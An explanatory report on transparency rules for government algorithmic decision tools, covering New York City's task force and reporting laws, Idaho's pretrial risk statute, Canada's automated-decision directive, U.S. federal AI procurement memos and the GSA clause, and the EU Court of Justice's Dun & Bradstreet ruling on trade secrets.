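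They also disagreed about whether they needed to see real systems. Two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning, complained to the City Council on April 4, 2019, almost 11 months after the mayor had appointed them. They said the city had not identified a single system for the task force despite many requests, and had suggested only the day before the hearing that two examples might be coming (Stoyanovich and Barocas 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*).

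The city had cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas replied that the task force could weigh such concerns only if it knew basic facts about actual systems. The members had been developing "ADS Cards", forms for collecting specific details from a system's developers and operators, but the city had the task force abandon them at the start of 2019. The two members never learned why. They asked the council to give the task force legal authority to demand information.

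The chairs' November 2019 report is more positive. It describes a rigorous process that collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and members. By then the task force had worked out a procedure for legal review and examined four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. This is consistent with the earlier testimony, because the chairs had conceded at the April hearing that they had not yet reviewed any city system. The four reviews must therefore have taken place in roughly the last seven months of an 18-month project, after much of the debate over definitions.

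Richardson is much more critical of the process. At the first public forum, the organizers cut the public comment period by 30 minutes. The chairs counted six community sessions across the five boroughs, but the city never advertised those in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx on the task force's website. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a civil liberties group, also complained that city officials had set the plans and meeting agendas in advance.

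AI Now published the shadow report, Whittaker endorsed it, and several contributors came from groups that had lobbied for stronger rules, so it is not a neutral source. But the chairs' own report supports the critics on the central point, because it acknowledges that members argued over whether to look at examples at all.

The task force's recommendations were general. It proposed a central body to guide agencies, collect information about the most important systems and publish that information where the law allowed. It also proposed an online portal where people could ask questions, along with guidelines for how agencies should answer. The guidelines, still to be written, would determine what an explanation should include, so nobody gained a right to the data or formula behind a decision. Some members wanted the central body to have enforcement powers, but the task force could not agree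 on this.

Most members agreed that vendors' proprietary restrictions could keep important information from the public, and they concluded that the subject needed further review. A comment in a compilation by the AI Now Institute (2019) gave them one model to consider, an Idaho law that stops vendors of pretrial risk assessments from claiming trade secrecy.

### What the city publishes now

On the day he released the report, November 19, 2019, de Blasio signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer within the Mayor's Office of Operations. A week later Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report on their systems every year. It became Local Law 35 in 2022, although the city's latest report dates it to 2021.

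The reporting law deals with the spreadsheet problem by covering fewer tools. An agency has to report a tool only if it meets three conditions, as the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) explains:

- It uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
- It makes or helps to make decisions about policies and carries them out.
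- The decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

Nineteen agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Another 39 took part but reported none. The list is similar to the one the council dropped from the bill in 2017.

Each entry the city publishes about a tool has a space for the vendor's name, and for 2025 the city asked agencies to describe vendors' roles in more detail. Entries also describe the tool's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs. People can learn from an entry that a tool exists and whom to ask about it, but the entry doesn't give them enough information to check a result.

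A tool at the Administration for Children's Services, the city's child welfare agency, shows the gap. The agency has 100 housing vouchers for families receiving its prevention services. Its model ranks families by their risk of applying for a homeless shelter within 12 months, and the agency uses the ranking as one of several ways to decide whom to help. According to the entry, the model uses records of families' involvement with child welfare, including investigations and time in foster care. The agency trained it on 140,242 observations and tested it on another 34,508.

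The entry does not give the weights or the test results. A family that suspected a mistake in its record could not use the entry to find out where it ranked or whether a correction would change its rank. The agency lists no vendor for this tool, so a company's trade secrets do not explain the missing details.

In November 2025 the council unanimously passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. The package has three main parts, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives* (2025):

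- Int. 199 creates an office to audit and monitor agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public.
- Int. 926 sets citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
- Int. 1024 makes the office publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

Much of this resembles AI Now's proposal, especially the assessments before use and the independent evaluation. Int. 199 would also give people a public platform for asking about a specific tool, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), which listed the bill as awaiting the mayor's signature. It is unclear whether the three bills have since taken effect. If they have, someone who doubts their score could complain to an office with the power to investigate the tool. Their access to the formula and data needed to check the score may depend on the office's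 standards and on what agencies can disclose under their contracts.

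## Procurement rules that make vendors disclose

A court that upholds a due process claim can usually order only the agency to act, and the agency may not have the information the affected person needs. Houston's school district could not have given teachers the EVAAS program, because SAS had kept it from the district too. An agency has more power while it is still choosing a product, because the vendor wants the sale and the agency can make disclosure a condition of it.

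Consent to disclosure also matters under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a government that reveals one may owe the owner compensation. Monsanto had given federal regulators research data in return for permission to sell pesticides. The Court held that revealing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep such secrets confidential, could require compensation. After 1978 the law set out how regulators might use and disclose the data, and a company that submitted data on those terms was not owed compensation when regulators followed them. A vendor that signs a contract with clear disclosure terms is in much the same position.

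An agency that wants disclosure must ask for it before signing the contract, which is why AI Now wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy at that stage. The vendor makes its promise to the agency, so an outsider usually cannot enforce it unless the contract gives them that right. If a teacher or defendant requests documents the agency has received, the trade secret exemption in public records law may still apply.

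Existing rules differ on both points. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code regulates pretrial risk assessment tools. Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. U.S. federal agencies that buy large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, follow the White House budget director's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Many of these agencies' contracts will also contain a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing. The law firm Wiley describes the clause in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

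| Rule | What the vendor discloses | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho statute | Records used to build and validate the tool | The public |
| Idaho statute | Calculations and data behind a defendant's score | The parties to the criminal case |
| Canadian directive | Every released version of the software | The department, which may test it for an audit, investigation or court case |
| White House memo | Use policy, technical summary and user guides, sometimes test results | The agency buying the LLM |
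| GSA clause | Proof of compliance, testing methods, notice of harmful changes | The agency buying the LLM |

### Idaho's law on pretrial tools

Idaho's law is a statute, not a contract term, but it works in a similar way, because a company that wants Idaho's courts to use its tool must accept the law's conditions. It took effect on July 1, 2019. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls Idaho the first state to pass a law specifically on this subject. The law has three main rules:

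- Anyone may inspect, audit and test the records and data that the builder used to build or validate the tool, as well as the continuing records of how officials use and validate it.
- If a court has considered the tool, or an expert witness has relied on it, a party to the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
- Neither the tool's builder nor its user may claim trade secrecy to block discovery of the records in the first rule, in a criminal or a civil case. Discovery is the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other or from outsiders.

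In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis needed something like the second rule. The calculations would have shown him whether COMPAS had added points because he was a man. But Idaho's law would not have covered his score, which appeared in a presentence report. EPIC writes that pretrial tools help inform both sentencing and bail decisions, but the statute's definition, as reprinted in LegalFix's *Section 19-1910* (2019), covers only tools that produce recommendations on bail or conditions of release. It also leaves out Medicaid budget formulas, even though Idaho's Medicaid department had fought to keep one secret a few years earlier.

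The bill's sponsor recalls in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the original version would have opened source code to researchers and the public and required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it. The strongest opposition came when it emerged that the tools could not pass that test. The enacted law does not require such proof or mention source code. Its phrase "information used by the builder to build" a tool might cover code, but a vendor could dispute this.

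Idaho's law also opens validation records but does not require a validation study. The Idaho Supreme Court's *In re* (2024) order goes further by letting the state's courts consider only approved pretrial tools from January 1, 2025. The order describes two tools, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, as nationally validated. A nationally validated tool may still predict poorly in Idaho, and the lack of local validation was one of the Wisconsin court's worries about COMPAS.

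Both tools have published scoring rules, so secrecy is less of a problem with them. The Public Safety Assessment's score for the risk of missing a court date adds up points like this:

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 4 |
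| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

Suppose a defendant has a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed court date, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. If the missed date belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct total is 2. A defense lawyer can find this mistake in minutes with the court record and the list of points. Checking whether a recent missed date deserves two points is much harder and requires the validation data.

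### Canada's right to test the software

Canada's directive covers federal decisions that a system makes or helps to make. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these include decisions on benefits and permits, appointments to public service jobs and investigations into someone's conduct. The directive protects federal employees as well as members of the public.

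When a department uses proprietary software, the vendor must give it every released version, and the department must keep them safe. Someone appealing a decision from last March needs the version the department used then, because a test of the current one might miss a fault that the vendor has since repaired.

The government also keeps the right to access and test the software when a specific audit, investigation, enforcement action or court case requires it, but must guard against unauthorized disclosure. A 2026 copy of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has the same wording on access and testing. An earlier text (Government of Canada, 2021) also allows the government to authorize outside parties to review and audit the software. The vendor's code can therefore stay confidential while someone other than the vendor checks it.

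A similar term could have changed the Houston case by giving the district a copy of the program and the right to bring in an auditor. The district could then have had a disputed score recalculated, provided it also had the statewide test data that EVAAS used.

However, the government decides when to use its right, and it may be the affected person's opponent in the case. The person directly receives a "meaningful explanation" of how and why the department made the decision, and the amount of detail depends on how serious the decision's effects are. An explanation can expose a wrong fact, such as an income figure from the wrong year, but it is less likely to reveal that the program multiplied the right figure by the wrong weight.

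### U.S. federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. When the White House (2025) announced them, an official blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." The purchasing memo, M-25-22, tells agencies to include contract terms on data rights, testing and monitoring, and avoiding dependence on a single vendor. It also tells them to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product.

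The other memo, the Office of Management and Budget's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI and comes closest to helping the affected person. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights. People affected by such decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement for a particular use. Even without a waiver, the requirement gives the person no right to see the formula or data.

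OMB's memo of December 2025 has a different purpose. It carries out an executive order that bars agencies from buying LLMs with ideological biases, and asks whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. Before buying an LLM, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable and unacceptable uses
- a "card" summarizing the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
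- tutorials, guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

If its planned use calls for more disclosure, an agency may also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, and any changes a reseller has made. But Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He also acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may depend on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

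Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

GSA's March 6, 2026 draft of its AI clause would have required documents on a system's known biases, among other things, according to *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026). After industry protested, GSA published a narrower draft on June 17, which stated that contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

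The clause is no longer a draft. GSA issued the final language in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can apply before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come. It is unclear whether the final clause kept the June draft's explicit protection for code and weights. Its main purpose is to protect the government's data from vendors, but it also requires some disclosure to the government. The reporter K. Sophie Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists several of the terms:

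- The contractor must report, within seven days, a material change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate.
- The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety.
- It may stop using the model at any time.

Contractors must also supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

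None of these disclosures goes to the person affected. Suppose an agency uses an LLM to summarize applications for disability benefits, and the summary leaves out a letter from the applicant's doctor. The model's average accuracy would not reveal the omission, and its weights would be of little use because nobody can work through billions of numbers by hand. The applicant would need the summary and her original file, both of which the agency should have. Secrecy about weights is a much bigger obstacle when a short formula sets the score, as it did in Idaho's Medicaid case.

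The federal rules would also do little for the people in the earlier cases. They bind federal agencies, but Houston's teachers, Loomis and the Idaho plaintiffs were dealing with state or local government. The December memo and the GSA clause are mainly about LLMs, so they generally wouldn't cover a conventional statistical model like EVAAS.

The June draft gave vendors a fair procedure of their own. Before a vendor could owe the costs of shutting down a model that broke the principles, the government had to give it written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The government also had to disclose enough information, in confidence, for the vendor to understand the finding against it, which is much the same as what Houston's teachers had asked for.

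### The vendors' case

A vendor may spend years collecting data and testing formulas. Copyright protects its code but not the underlying method, so a rival that learns the method can write its own program and charge less. Trade secret protection also ends once the information becomes generally known. If a court later decides that an agency should not have published a formula, it cannot make the formula secret again.

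These are good reasons not to publish everything but much weaker reasons to refuse a confidential check. Under a protective order, a judge can let a person's lawyer and expert see the secret, forbid them to use it outside the case and punish them if they do. In the Idaho case, the judge thought such an order would address most of a publisher's concerns about its assessment booklet. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to give a murder defendant's experts the source code of its DNA analysis software under a protective order. The company had offered access only on terms that the defense considered too restrictive.

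Protective orders work best when few people need access. A court can keep track of one expert, but a district with thousands of teachers would struggle to enforce thousands of confidentiality agreements. Hiring experts is also expensive.

An independent auditor could solve both problems. The auditor would hold the program and the data, recalculate a disputed score, and report whether it was right without showing the teacher the formula. An agency could write this service into its contract and include the cost in the price. Because the teacher would have to trust the auditor, someone other than the vendor should choose and pay the auditor, and the teacher should be able to question them at a hearing. The Houston ruling left open whether even this would satisfy due process.

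Vendors and agencies also worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. The risk depends on the inputs. A defendant cannot change an old conviction, but someone answering a questionnaire about their need for care can exaggerate. Agencies can reduce the risk by releasing the calculation only after a decision, and only to the person it concerns. Some risk remains because people may share what they learn or face the same assessment again next year. An agency can also verify answers that are easy to fake. Some of what looks like gaming is harmless. For example, defendants who learn that missed court dates raise their risk scores might be more likely to turn up.

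The last argument is that strict terms drive vendors away, and there is some evidence for it. The association that owned the disability assessment Idaho planned to use declined to renew its contract in a dispute partly over access to the manual, and Houston's teachers' union said no vendor would make its scores verifiable. Industry groups made a similar argument about the GSA clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, told Will that parts of the final version could still make it harder for companies to sell to the government. PSC (2026), a contractors' group, had asked for lighter compliance burdens in the June draft.

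The comments on the clause are weak evidence about trade secrets, however, because they come from sellers who want easier terms, and many of their objections concern other provisions. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies about issues including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the political neutrality rules. Idaho's courts did find two pretrial tools with published scoring rules, but simple public formulas may not exist for every task. An agency that can find only secret products may have to pay more, build its own or do without a score.

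### Letting a court or regulator see the secret

European law offers another way to settle a trade secret claim. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it resisted giving details, citing trade secrets. Her dispute was with a private company and fell under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

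In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice held on February 27, 2025, that the company must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable method might be to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a customer learns that removing an unpaid bill would have raised her score, she knows which record to check.

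If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot have a rule that normally denies access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

This prevents the company from judging its own claim. New York's 2018 task force law, by contrast, exempted proprietary information without assigning anyone to test a vendor's claim. Even when a regulator or judge reviews the claim, the customer depends on that person's ability to understand the material, and she may still get too little information to recalculate her score.
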